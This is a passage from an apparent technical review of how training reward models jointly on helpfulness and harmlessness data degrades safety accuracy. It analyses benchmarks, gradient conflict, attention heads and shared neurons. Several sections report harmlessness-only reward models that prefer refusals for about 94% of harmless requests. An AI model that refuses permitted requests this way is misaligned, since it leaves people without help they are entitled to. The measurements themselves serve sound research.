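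The losses may be uneven partly because helpfulness training favors answering some requests more strongly than others. The helpfulness-only models preferred the refusal for only 0.22% of the dangerous requests, against nearly 19% of the offensive ones, where mixed training did far less damage. But the mixed models lost 58 points on Do Not Answer and 13 on XSTest's harmful requests, even though the helpfulness-only models scored about the same on both, so something else about the questions or the answers must matter too.

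Mixed training lowered scores much less on the helpfulness tasks than on the safety tasks. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the helpfulness-only models scored 51.3% and the mixed models 50.4%. Over the eight safety tasks, the harmlessness-only models averaged 70.8% and the mixed models 60.6%. On each safety task, the mixed models scored between the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. On the two safety tasks with harmless requests that sound alarming, the helpfulness-only models did best, and the mixed models scored about 27 and 34 points lower.

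### Refusing everything

The harmlessness-only models are an unusual baseline because they came close to always preferring refusals. They got only 5.76% of XSTest's harmless requests right, so they preferred the refusal about 94% of the time when they should have preferred the answer. A program that always scored refusals higher, without reading the request, would get 100% on every task that calls for refusal.

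A simple way to check what the models learned is to compare how often they prefer a refusal on XSTest's harmful requests and on its harmless ones:

| Training data | Prefers refusal, harmful request | Prefers refusal, harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4 points |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3 points |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50 points |

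Neither single-objective model distinguished much between the two kinds of request, since one nearly always favoured refusing and the other nearly always favoured answering. Only the mixed models learned to tell the requests apart to any useful degree, which is evidence against the idea that joint training destroyed an understanding of safety. Most of what joint training removed on XSTest was a blanket preference for refusals.

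The loss still matters, because a mixed model that prefers the compliant answer to 58% of dangerous requests would reward a policy for giving such answers. The result also meets the definition of negative transfer, since the backbone and the safety pairs are the same in both models. But the mixed model had to learn *when* to refuse, while the harmlessness-only model could do well on these tests without learning that. A gap between them may therefore come from the difficulty of the combined task as well as from interference between gradients.

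A better baseline would be a safety-only model trained partly on harmless requests that sound dangerous, with labels favouring the helpful answer. This model would have to learn to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones before any general helpfulness data were added. If adding the helpfulness data then lowered its accuracy on dangerous requests, a blanket preference for refusals in the baseline could no longer explain the drop.

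The proportions of the data may also explain the harm. There were nearly three helpfulness pairs for every safety pair, which may have given helpfulness too much weight, and the curves in Bai and colleagues suggest that small models are sensitive to this. Because Tanwar and Atanasova trained their mixed models at only one ratio, their results can't show whether the harm is what Jiang and colleagues call weak, which a different weight would remove, or strong, which persists at every positive weight. A balanced run with all the safety pairs and an equal number of helpfulness pairs would have taken little compute and been very informative.

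The choice of checkpoint may have tilted the models further toward helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova measured validation accuracy every 500 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. For a mixed model, the validation data covered both objectives. If that data had the same proportions as the training data, a checkpoint that gained one point on helpfulness and lost two on safety would have scored higher overall.

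### Smaller losses in larger models

Results for the separate backbones show how much the averages conceal. Each cell gives accuracy with harmlessness-only training, followed by accuracy with mixed training.

| Backbone | Dangerous requests | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should refuse | Average of all eight safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 84.7 → 15.3 | 88.7 → 20.3 | 97.4 → 69.7 | 69.3 → 50.7 |
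| SmolLM2, 360M | 91.0 → 35.7 | 93.1 → 30.9 | 98.1 → 89.6 | 71.1 → 62.8 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 99.7 → 69.0 | 91.7 → 41.2 | 99.8 → 98.1 | 72.5 → 72.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 99.3 → 37.7 | 86.0 → 30.9 | 97.8 → 80.5 | 70.4 → 57.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 100.0 → 47.3 | 86.0 → 32.8 | 99.6 → 90.5 | 71.0 → 61.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 100.0 → 44.3 | 86.8 → 30.9 | 99.4 → 88.1 | 70.5 → 58.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the damage shrinks on all three tasks as the models get larger. The loss on XSTest's harmful requests falls from 28 points to less than two, and the loss on dangerous requests more than halves. The largest model also distinguishes best between harmful and harmless requests. It prefers refusals for 98% of XSTest's harmful requests and 32% of its harmless ones, a difference of 66 points, compared with 36 for the smallest model.

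GPT-2 shows no such steady trend. Its medium version did slightly better than its large one on each of these measures, but the large version's mixed runs varied widely. Their validation accuracy had a reported spread of 3.5 across seeds, compared with at most 0.62 for any other backbone's mixed runs. A steady trend across three sizes in one family is weak evidence for a scaling law, but its direction agrees with what Bai and colleagues found across a much wider range of sizes.

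The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the clearest example in these data of a safety average hiding losses on individual safety tasks. Its average over the eight tasks fell only from 72.5% to 72.1%, but it lost 31 points on dangerous requests and 50 on Do Not Answer. Gains on harmless requests for which the harmlessness-only model had favored refusals almost exactly offset these losses.

The validation scores offer a check that doesn't depend on how public benchmarks score refusals. They aren't directly comparable, because Tanwar and Atanasova scored helpfulness-only models on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, harmlessness-only models on the harmlessness pairs, and mixed models on both. But two specialised models, each used only on its own kind of pair, would together score somewhere between the two single-objective results on any blend of the two sets. For the smallest SmolLM2 backbone, those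 results were 70.3% and 70.6%, and the mixed model got 64.4%, about six points less. For the largest, the specialised models got 74.5% and 73.8%, and the mixed model got 73.2%, roughly one point less.

The mixed model fell short in this way on all six backbones. This is probably the best evidence in the study that joint training harms performance, since a model can't do well on these pairs just by favouring refusals everywhere. However, a single combined score doesn't show whether the mixed models lost accuracy on helpfulness pairs, on safety pairs or on both.

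### How much the mixed models retained

Tanwar and Atanasova also propose a measure called behavioural retention. Let C_H, C_S and C_HS be the sets of test items that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

It is the mixed model's accuracy on the items that at least one specialised model gets right. The average was 0.62 on safety tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. The score was 0.96 on the hard portion of AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, and 0.87 on offensive requests, but only 0.33 on Do Not Answer. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that coarse behaviour survives joint training while more specialised behaviour degrades.

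Retention is a problematic measure because its denominator counts every item that either single-objective model gets right. If one model always refuses and the other always answers, one of them is right on every test item, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy and reaches 1 only if the mixed model makes no mistakes. Retention therefore compares the mixed model with a perfect selector that knows in advance which of the two models will be right on each item, and no single-objective model comes near that standard either.

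The adversarial parts of LLMBar show this effect. LLMBar tests whether a reward model can recognise the answer that follows the instructions when the other one looks better on the surface. On one of these parts, the harmlessness-only models scored 74.3%, the helpfulness-only models 23.5% and the mixed models 21.4%. Retention was only 0.24, but most of the apparent loss reflects how poorly helpfulness training itself does on this task. If the mixed models had been exact copies of the helpfulness-only ones, their retention would still have been between about 0.24 and 0.32, depending on how far the specialised models' correct items overlap.

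Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the 74.3% as evidence that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers, but the models may simply give lower scores to answers that look helpful. On the hard portion of AlpacaEval, the helpfulness-only models got 96% right. The harmlessness-only models got 16%, so they must usually have scored the worse answer higher. A model that marks down helpful-looking answers would fail AlpacaEval but pass a test in which the more impressive answer is wrong. If that explains the result, joint training did not remove a real ability to detect deceptive answers.

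A further result concerns the size of the scores. Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores tended to be weaker and closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. Inconsistent labels would have this effect under the Bradley-Terry loss, because the best gap for a pair shrinks as the labels approach an even split. It could also come from a network that is unsure which standard applies. Either way, accuracy misses this change, and a policy may receive a weaker signal even where the ranking survives. (Tanwar and Atanasova trace the tension to neurons that both objectives use.)

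### Evidence from models with seven and eight billion parameters

Siththaranjan and colleagues made a similar three-way comparison by training a low-rank adapter on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. They tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
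|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness data chose the harmful response in about 7 of 187 pairs, compared with about 47 for the model trained on both kinds of data. Training on both lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points relative to training on helpfulness data alone. As with the smaller models, the harmlessness-only model judged helpfulness at chance level, so part of its success on harmlessness may again come from favouring refusals regardless of the request.

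Siththaranjan and colleagues also changed the data to sharpen the conflict. With HH-RLHF's original labels, they found that the combined models could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard, which was harmlessness for harmful prompts and helpfulness for the rest. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard lay behind a label. The figures in the table come from this altered dataset, so they show what happens when one score has to fit contradictory labels, not what ordinary HH-RLHF training does to a model of this size.

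The training schedule is a smaller complication. The single-objective models trained for two epochs and the combined model for one, so that all of them would take about the same number of gradient steps. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the combined model saw each safety label half as often as the harmlessness-only model did, so any difference in their safety performance may partly reflect the reduced safety training.

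The abandoned first attempt may be the more relevant finding. It supports the conjecture by Bai and colleagues about sorting prompts first, in a model small enough for an academic group to train. But a model that chooses its standard by how a prompt looks could choose the wrong one for a jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request as something else. Good results on plainly harmful requests wouldn't rule out this failure.

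Two papers from 2025 provide indirect evidence at about the same scale. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compares 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 pairs each. One model was trained only on a psychological counselling dataset, one only on a second dataset labelled "Help", and one on half from each. The mixed model essentially matched the other two with half as much of each one's data. It got 95.8% on counselling pairs, against 96.3% for the counselling model, and 89.6% on RewardBench, against 88.8% for the "Help" model.

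This experiment is closer to Bai and colleagues' experiment with summaries than to a test of helpfulness against harmlessness, because neither dataset is a safety dataset. It confirms that sharing parameters need not worsen performance when the preferences are compatible. The same paper credits counselling data with better results on RewardBench's safety category, arguing that good counselling teaches a model to prefer responsible redirection to naive compliance. That would be *positive* transfer to safety, from data in which the safe answer is also the helpful one.

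The other paper, *Think Twice* (2025), presents reward models that reason before they score. Its ablation removes one training dataset at a time. Removing the only dataset with safety data lowered the score on RMB, a safety-focused benchmark, by 5.0 points, more than removing any other dataset. The remaining data therefore couldn't substitute for the safety pairs. The ablation can't show whether the other data harm safety when the safety pairs are present, because it includes no model trained on safety data alone.

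### Conflict as damage from later fine-tuning

A different approach is to train on everything first, then push the model towards one objective and see what breaks. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, built a measure on this idea called Alignment Dimension Conflict. Suppose a dataset has n dimensions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They train a reward model on all of them and record its accuracy u_s on each dimension s. Then they make n copies, fine-tune copy i further on dimension i alone, and record its new accuracy ū_{i,s} on every dimension. The conflict score is

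$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

The formula ignores improvements, squares every loss and averages the result. Wu, Jiang and colleagues applied it to reward models built on a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Pairs | Conflict score | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH data | 2 | 170,000 | 85.04 | 56.72 |
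| UltraFeedback | 4 | 64,000 | 67.23 | 68.34 |
| Hummer, ordinary sampling | 6 | 46,000 | 14.35 | 68.55 |
| Hummer, adaptive sampling | 6 | 46,000 | 11.04 | 71.52 |

If the changes in accuracy are in percentage points, the square root of the score gives a typical loss of about 9 points for Anthropic's data and about 3 for Hummer with its sampling rule, which draws more data from dimensions that lag behind. Because the formula squares losses, very different patterns can produce the same score. For Anthropic's data, 85.04 could mean that each objective loses 9.2 points when the model trains further on the other, or that one loses 13 points and the other none. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether safety is the objective that loses accuracy.

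Most importantly, the score measures forgetting. In joint training, every time a helpfulness pair pushes the safety loss up, the safety pairs can push it back down. During the second stage of this procedure there are no safety pairs, so w is zero and any gradient conflict raises the safety loss unopposed. The joint model is also an unfavourable place to start from. At a minimum of the joint loss, g_H = −wg_S, so unless both gradients are zero, a small step on helpfulness alone changes the safety loss by

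$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\, g_H\cdot g_S = \eta\, w\,\|g_S\|^2 > 0.$$

The safety loss is therefore almost certain to rise, even if the joint model was as good at safety as a model trained on safety alone. Accuracy falls only if this rise changes how pairs rank, so a large conflict score is still informative. Developers can take it as a warning that a jointly trained reward model may lose accuracy when it is specialised further. Such specialisation is common in practice, but it is a separate situation from joint training.

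Scores are also hard to compare between datasets because the formula averages over all ordered pairs of dimensions, of which there are two when n is 2 and 30 when n is 6. If training on one dimension lowers another by 13 points and nothing else changes, then with two dimensions the score is 169/2, or about 85, and with six it is 169/30, or about 6. Adding four neutral dimensions would reduce the score by a factor of 15 without making the original conflict milder. This dilution may explain some of the difference in score between Anthropic's data and Hummer.

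The choice of dimensions matters even more here. Wu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare sample answers from UltraFeedback, name the qualities that made one better than the other, and then condense 37 such qualities into six that conflict as little as possible. The six are accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity, which leaves out safety. Hummer's low score shows that one can choose dimensions of answer quality that conflict little, but it is not evidence that anyone has reconciled helpfulness with harmlessness.

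Their test on jailbreak pairs is more directly relevant to safety. It uses the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues to measure how often a reward model prefers the harmful answer. The model trained on Anthropic's data preferred it in 46.2% of the pairs. Further fine-tuning on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 points, while further fine-tuning on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points. For the UltraFeedback model, extra training on instruction following raised the rate by 8.5 points. For Hummer's model with adaptive sampling, the rate never rose by more than 3.6 points, and extra training on empathy lowered it by 11.7 points.

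The changes are in the expected directions, but the starting points are odd. Before the extra fine-tuning, the three models preferred the harmful answer at almost the same rate: 46.2% for Anthropic's data, 46.6% for UltraFeedback and 46.4% for Hummer. Anthropic's data contain tens of thousands of harmlessness comparisons and Hummer has no safety dimension, so one would expect the model trained on Anthropic's data to do better than the Hummer model, unless the helpfulness pairs cancelled the benefit of the safety pairs or the safety pairs taught little that applies to disguised requests. A harmlessness-only model trained from the same backbone would have separated these explanations. The large improvement after extra harmlessness training favours the first, since it shows that the same kind of data can change the score substantially when helpfulness pairs no longer counteract it.

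## Measurements of gradients and neurons inside models

Test accuracy can show that joint training made a reward model less accurate on safety, but not whether the two losses were pushing its parameters in opposite directions. To find out, researchers can compare the losses' gradients during training or look for the neurons each objective depends on. The gradient evidence on safety and helpfulness comes from policies. The main evidence on reward models comes from Tanwar and Atanasova, who examined neurons in the same 54 models whose accuracy they tested.

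### How to measure gradient conflict

The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_H,g_S)=\frac{g_H\cdot g_S}{\|g_H\|\,\|g_S\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Any negative value counts as gradient conflict.

Researchers can compute the cosine between the two gradients over all parameters, or separately for each layer or attention head (a unit within a layer that determines how much each other word matters for the current one). The cosine for the whole network is a weighted sum of the cosines for its parts, with the most weight on parts where both gradients are long. If half the network has a cosine of 0.4 and the other half −0.4, and each gradient is equally long in both halves, the overall cosine is zero.

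Averaging over training can hide conflict in the same way. *ORPG* (2026), which trains a policy on several rewards, notes that the average cosine for a training step can be positive while some updates within that step conflict. Some researchers therefore count conflicts instead. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a conflict ratio as the fraction of sampled gradient pairs that conflict. *ACE-SQL* (2026), which trains one backbone to find the relevant parts of a database and write queries for it, reports that this ratio stayed high throughout training.

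A conflict ratio counts a cosine of −0.001 the same as one of −0.9, so it should be reported with the average cosine. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) warns that a single outlying gradient can distort that average. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports average cosines of −0.14 and −0.06 between two losses in a video generator and treats both as active conflict. Whether −0.06 is large depends on the average cosine between unrelated gradients.

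The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d. If the axes are rotated so that the first direction lies along axis one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine therefore has a size of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in a million. Half of these cosines are negative, so two unrelated objectives would have a conflict ratio of 50% and almost no effect on each other.

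Real gradients are far from random, but their structure can also keep them nearly perpendicular. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) splits the cosine similarity of two answers' gradients into the similarity of the model's prediction errors and the similarity of its internal activations. These factors multiply, so if each is 0.3, the cosine is only 0.09. If the two answers use separate hidden dimensions, the cosine is near zero no matter how similar the errors are.

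Noise pulls the measured cosine towards zero as well. A gradient from a small batch is the true gradient plus random error, and the error makes it longer without making it agree more with anything else. If ν is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true gradient, then roughly

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+\nu_H)(1+\nu_S)}}.$$

With ν = 9 for both objectives, a true cosine of −0.5 is measured as −0.05. Researchers can correct for this by comparing two separate batches from the *same* objective, whose expected cosine is about 1/(1 + ν), or 0.1 here. Dividing −0.05 by √(0.1 × 0.1) recovers −0.5. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a weak measured conflict is a strong one reduced by noise, or whether a high conflict ratio is due only to noise. This problem arose in the robot-control data described earlier,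 where batches from the same task conflicted almost as often as batches from different tasks.

### Conflict in a policy's attention heads

The most detailed numbers come from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*. They studied three policies with seven or eight billion parameters. For each attention head, they computed one gradient from 500 harmful prompts, with refusal as the target, and another from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They report conflict as (1 − cos)/2, which is 0.5 for perpendicular gradients. Converted back to cosines, the averages for each quarter of the heads are:

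| Policy | Most conflicting quarter | Second | Third | Least conflicting quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The mean cosine over all heads is slightly positive in every policy, at 0.05 or less, so safety and general knowledge would seem barely to interact if only the average were reported. Random directions can't explain the extremes, because Cai and colleagues measured only the query matrices, where each head in Llama has about 524,000 weights, and random directions of that size would have cosines of around 0.001. However, sorting heads by a noisy measurement exaggerates the extremes, and there is no same-objective comparison to show by how much. Part of the opposition may also come from format, because an MMLU answer is one letter and a refusal is a sentence.

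To test whether these heads matter, Cai and colleagues combined the gradient score with a sensitivity measure based on how much masking a head changed accuracy and refusals. They then trained each policy on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful and half benign, adjusting only some of the heads. Each cell gives average general ability, then average safety, in percent.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
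|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the lowest-conflict quarter preserved the most general ability in all three policies. Cai and colleagues go further and conclude that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss, but their results for Llama are evidence against this. When they trained every head except the highest-conflict quarter, general ability was 56.0%. When they left out the lowest-conflict quarter instead, it was 57.8%. Both are about 20 points better than training all the heads, so which of the two quarters they left out made little difference.

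The gradient score alone is also a poor predictor of how much MMLU accuracy a policy loses per point of safety gained. Its correlation with that loss was −0.13 for Llama, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.67 for Mistral, against at least 0.94 for the combined score. Each correlation is based on only four groups of heads, and with four points even 0.9 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Which heads appear to conflict also depends on the comparison data. When 100 grade-school maths problems replaced the MMLU questions, the best quarter of heads to train was the third for Llama and the second for Qwen, rather than the fourth.

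Cai and colleagues also combined head selection with PCGrad, Yu and colleagues' projection method, which removes the component of one gradient that opposes another. With all heads trained, PCGrad raised general ability from 36.8% to 59.7% in Llama, from 49.9% to 74.1% in Qwen and from 26.1% to 38.6% in Mistral. Safety hardly changed in Llama but fell by about 12 points in Qwen and 14 in Mistral. Restricting PCGrad to the lowest-conflict quarter of heads raised general ability by another five points in Llama, made no difference in Qwen and lowered it by two points in Mistral. Safety recovered by three points in Qwen and six in Mistral.

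PCGrad's gain probably doesn't come entirely from removing conflict. The method needs a second gradient to project against, so it used MMLU questions that ordinary safety training did not. Mistral with PCGrad scored 53.1% on MMLU, above the original policy's 47.0%, which looks more like learning from those questions than avoiding damage. The experiments also cover only the general ability a policy loses in safety training. They don't test how much safety it loses when it learns to be useful, and that harm could differ in size even though the inner product of two gradients is the same in both directions.

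### Conflicting steps and conflicting labels

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of two losses at each step of fine-tuning a Llama policy. One loss trained the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the other trained it to refuse harmful requests even when the neurons most important for refusal were switched off. The paper plots the cosine and reports that the gradients conflicted in "a large fraction" of steps, but gives no percentage. Since unrelated gradients conflict half the time, that statement alone is weak evidence of interference.

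In the full method, whenever the two gradients conflict, one of them, chosen at random, loses the component that opposes the other. In an ablation, Gao and colleagues simply added the gradients instead. Sentiment accuracy fell from 92% to 59%, close to guessing between two classes. Safety also got worse, with an attack that disables safety neurons succeeding 80% of the time, compared with 4% under the full method.

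Gradient conflict at a single small step can't make both objectives worse, because a small step down the summed gradient always lowers the summed loss, so at least one objective must improve. The damage to both suggests that the steps were too long for a curved loss surface, or that optimisation failed in some other way. A variant that projected both gradients at once also removed the conflict but reached only 66%. The two losses shared one low-rank adapter, so competition for its capacity may also have caused the damage. Sentiment classification is also a much narrower objective than helpfulness.

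In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) derive when gradients must conflict, but do not measure any. They call a preference pair reward-consistent if the preferred answer is better on every objective. For two existing methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, they prove that adding a second objective produces no conflicting gradient on a pair if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

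The same reasoning applies to a reward model with one head. Let Δ be the score of the refusal minus the score of the robbery plan, and let p be the probability the model gives to the refusal. The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇Δ for a label favouring the refusal and p∇Δ for a label favouring the plan. Their cosine is exactly −1 in a network of any size, because they are multiples of ∇Δ with opposite signs. This result covers only conflicting labels for the same pair. For labels on different pairs, as in HH-RLHF, the cosine could take any value.

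Xu and colleagues found that in 40% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, the preferred answer was no better than the rejected one on harmlessness. To test whether such pairs do the damage, they trained a Llama 3 policy on harmlessness first and then on different selections of helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback:

| Helpfulness pairs used | Harmless answers | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
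| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Consistent pairs from the original data preserved harmlessness but taught much less helpfulness, so the policy may have stayed safe because it changed less. The experiment in the last row largely addresses this concern. Xu and colleagues sampled eight new answers per prompt and chose consistent pairs with a large difference in helpfulness. The policy became almost as helpful as with the original data and kept 28 points more of its harmlessness. Because harmlessness training ended before helpfulness training began, the experiment tests forgetting rather than joint training.

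### The missing measurement in reward models

No published study appears to report the cosine similarity between the gradients of a reward model's helpfulness and safety losses. This is surprising because explaining negative transfer by gradient conflict depends on this value, and measuring it takes little compute. A model with 1.7 billion parameters would be large enough to start with.

A researcher would save checkpoints while training a model on both helpfulness and safety pairs. At each checkpoint, they would compute the Bradley-Terry gradient for each layer on several large batches of each kind, then compare batches within and between the two objectives. Early and middle checkpoints matter most, since the two gradients normally oppose each other at a joint minimum. Preference pairs of article summaries would be a useful control, because Bai and colleagues found that a large reward model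 could learn them alongside the other data without loss of performance.

Late checkpoints are harder to interpret because confidently ranked pairs produce almost no loss gradient. If the cosine rises towards zero late in training, the conflict may have gone, or the conflicting pairs may just contribute too little to the average to affect it. Also recording the gradients of the score differences, which don't shrink with confidence in this way, would distinguish the two cases.

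The researcher would still need to test whether the cosines predict harm to safety performance. After each measurement, they could take one small training step on helpfulness pairs alone and record the change in safety loss and in the number of correctly ranked safety pairs. Existing results suggest two predictions. Conflict with helpfulness should be stronger for requests like those in Do Not Answer, where mixed training did far more damage than on XSTest's harmful requests. The cosines should also become less negative as models grow, because Bai and colleagues found larger models more robust. If neither prediction held, gradient conflict would be a poor explanation of the damage.

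### Neurons that both objectives use

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons, and each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the text. For each of the trained helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged every neuron's activation over the kind of data the model had learned from and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.

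The sets from the two single-objective models overlapped by about 50% (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), so about two-thirds of each set also appeared in the other. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%, while two random tenths of a whole network would overlap by only about 5%. Much of the 50% overlap therefore arises because both models' selected neurons lie in the same layers, mostly late ones.

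The remaining gap between 30% and 50% need not come from reward training. Both models started from the same pretrained backbone, and some of its neurons may fire strongly on almost any text. The random control doesn't account for how active a neuron was before reward training, so it can't rule this out. High activity is an indirect sign of importance in a reward model, where only the difference between two answers' scores counts. A neuron that fires equally on both answers may contribute nothing to the ranking. Tanwar and Atanasova found that activations on preferred and rejected answers differed very little on average.

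They then removed groups of neurons from the mixed models by setting their activations to zero. Removing the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found only in the harmlessness set lowered it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, and removing those found only in the helpfulness set lowered it by 0.0 and 0.8. Given the reported overlap, the shared group has about twice as many neurons as either of the others, so removing it should lower accuracy more for that reason alone, though probably not eight times as much.

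The averages hide some of what happens on individual safety tasks. The table gives the mixed models' accuracy in percent before and after each removal.

| Safety task | Before | Shared removed | Harmlessness set only removed | Helpfulness set only removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 87.3 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 88.3 | 65.2 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
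| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 43.6 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 45.1 |
| Do Not Answer, should refuse | 32.3 | 38.9 | 28.1 | 32.8 |
| XSTest, should respond | 62.3 | 56.5 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 55.3 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 53.4 |

Removing the shared neurons moved accuracy towards 50% on five of the six tasks, whether it started above or below. General damage would have the same effect, because a broken reward model ranks pairs at random. Removing the harmlessness neurons made the models prefer refusals less often on all six tasks, which lowered accuracy where they should refuse and raised it where they should respond, as one would expect if these neurons promote refusal. The gains and losses nearly cancel in the average, so the harmlessness neurons look unimportant there even though they show the clearest sign of a specific function.

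When Tanwar and Atanasova removed the top neurons from the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell by 12 points on safety tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. They infer that these neurons suppress helpfulness. Movement towards chance also weakens this conclusion, because the harmlessness-only models had scored far below 50% on several helpfulness tasks. Accuracy rose from 16% to 34% on the hard part of AlpacaEval and fell from 74% to 62% on an adversarial part of LLMBar, and random rankings would move both scores in those directions.

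Zeroing neurons badly damages these models on HH-RLHF itself. The mixed models ranked between 64% and 73% of validation pairs correctly. With their own top 10% of neurons set to zero, they ranked between 48% and 61% of test pairs correctly, and four of the six backbones were within three points of chance. When each activation was instead replaced with its average value, a gentler intervention, the largest SmolLM2 model still got 72% right, while the 360-million-parameter one got 7%. Tanwar and Atanasova chose zeroing because it varied less between runs, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the method.

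Joint training tended to harm backbones more when they depended less on these neurons. One might expect the opposite if this dependence caused the tension between objectives. Both columns give average points lost on the eight safety tasks.

| Backbone | Lost through mixed training | Lost when the mixed model's top neurons are zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 8.3 | 18.7 |
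| GPT-2 medium | 9.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 small | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 18.6 | 9.5 |

This is probably because a better mixed model has more accuracy to lose. These figures include all of the mixed model's top neurons, not only the shared ones, but they suggest that a large drop after removal mostly reflects how well a model worked before.

### Patching activations between models

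Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to study what the shared neurons represent, since removing a neuron shows only that it matters. They ran a mixed model but replaced the activations of its shared neurons with those from the helpfulness-only model, then repeated this with activations from the harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

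On safety tasks, the average score was −0.5 for the shared neurons and 0.375 for randomly chosen ones. If every replacement had some effect, −0.5 means that the two models pushed in opposite directions in three cases out of four. This is the best evidence in the study that the shared neurons carry conflicting information. On helpfulness tasks, however, the score was −0.039, which is almost an even split. Also, a second random set, used as the control for the unshared neurons, scored 0.000 on safety tasks, so two randomly chosen sets can differ by almost 0.4.

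The score counts only the direction of each change, so a change of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 30 points. It is also unsurprising that the shared neurons push in opposite directions on these tasks. The single-objective models have blanket preferences for refusing or answering, so copying enough of either model's internal state should push a mixed model towards that model's preference.

Separately trained models may not use the same neuron in the same way. Sharing a pretrained backbone makes rough agreement likely, but Tanwar and Atanasova updated every parameter, including the later weights that determine how a neuron affects the score. An activation that raises the score in one model could therefore lower it in another, even if the neuron responds to the same feature of the text in both. This means patching can't distinguish competition between the two objectives for a neuron from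 a difference in how the two models use it. A more direct test would be to train new mixed models with a penalty that keeps the objectives on separate neurons, and check whether their safety accuracy recovers.

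## Tests of gradient projection

Gradient projection, also known as gradient surgery, removes the part of the helpfulness gradient that opposes the safety gradient before updating the network. It is a possible remedy, and it also tests whether gradient conflict causes the loss of safety, because if it does, removing the conflict should restore safety. Nearly all the experiments train policies rather than reward models. The one substantial test on reward models used a related method and recovered no safety accuracy.

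### Four rules for combining two gradients

In the earlier example, g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1), and a step along their plain sum raises safety loss.

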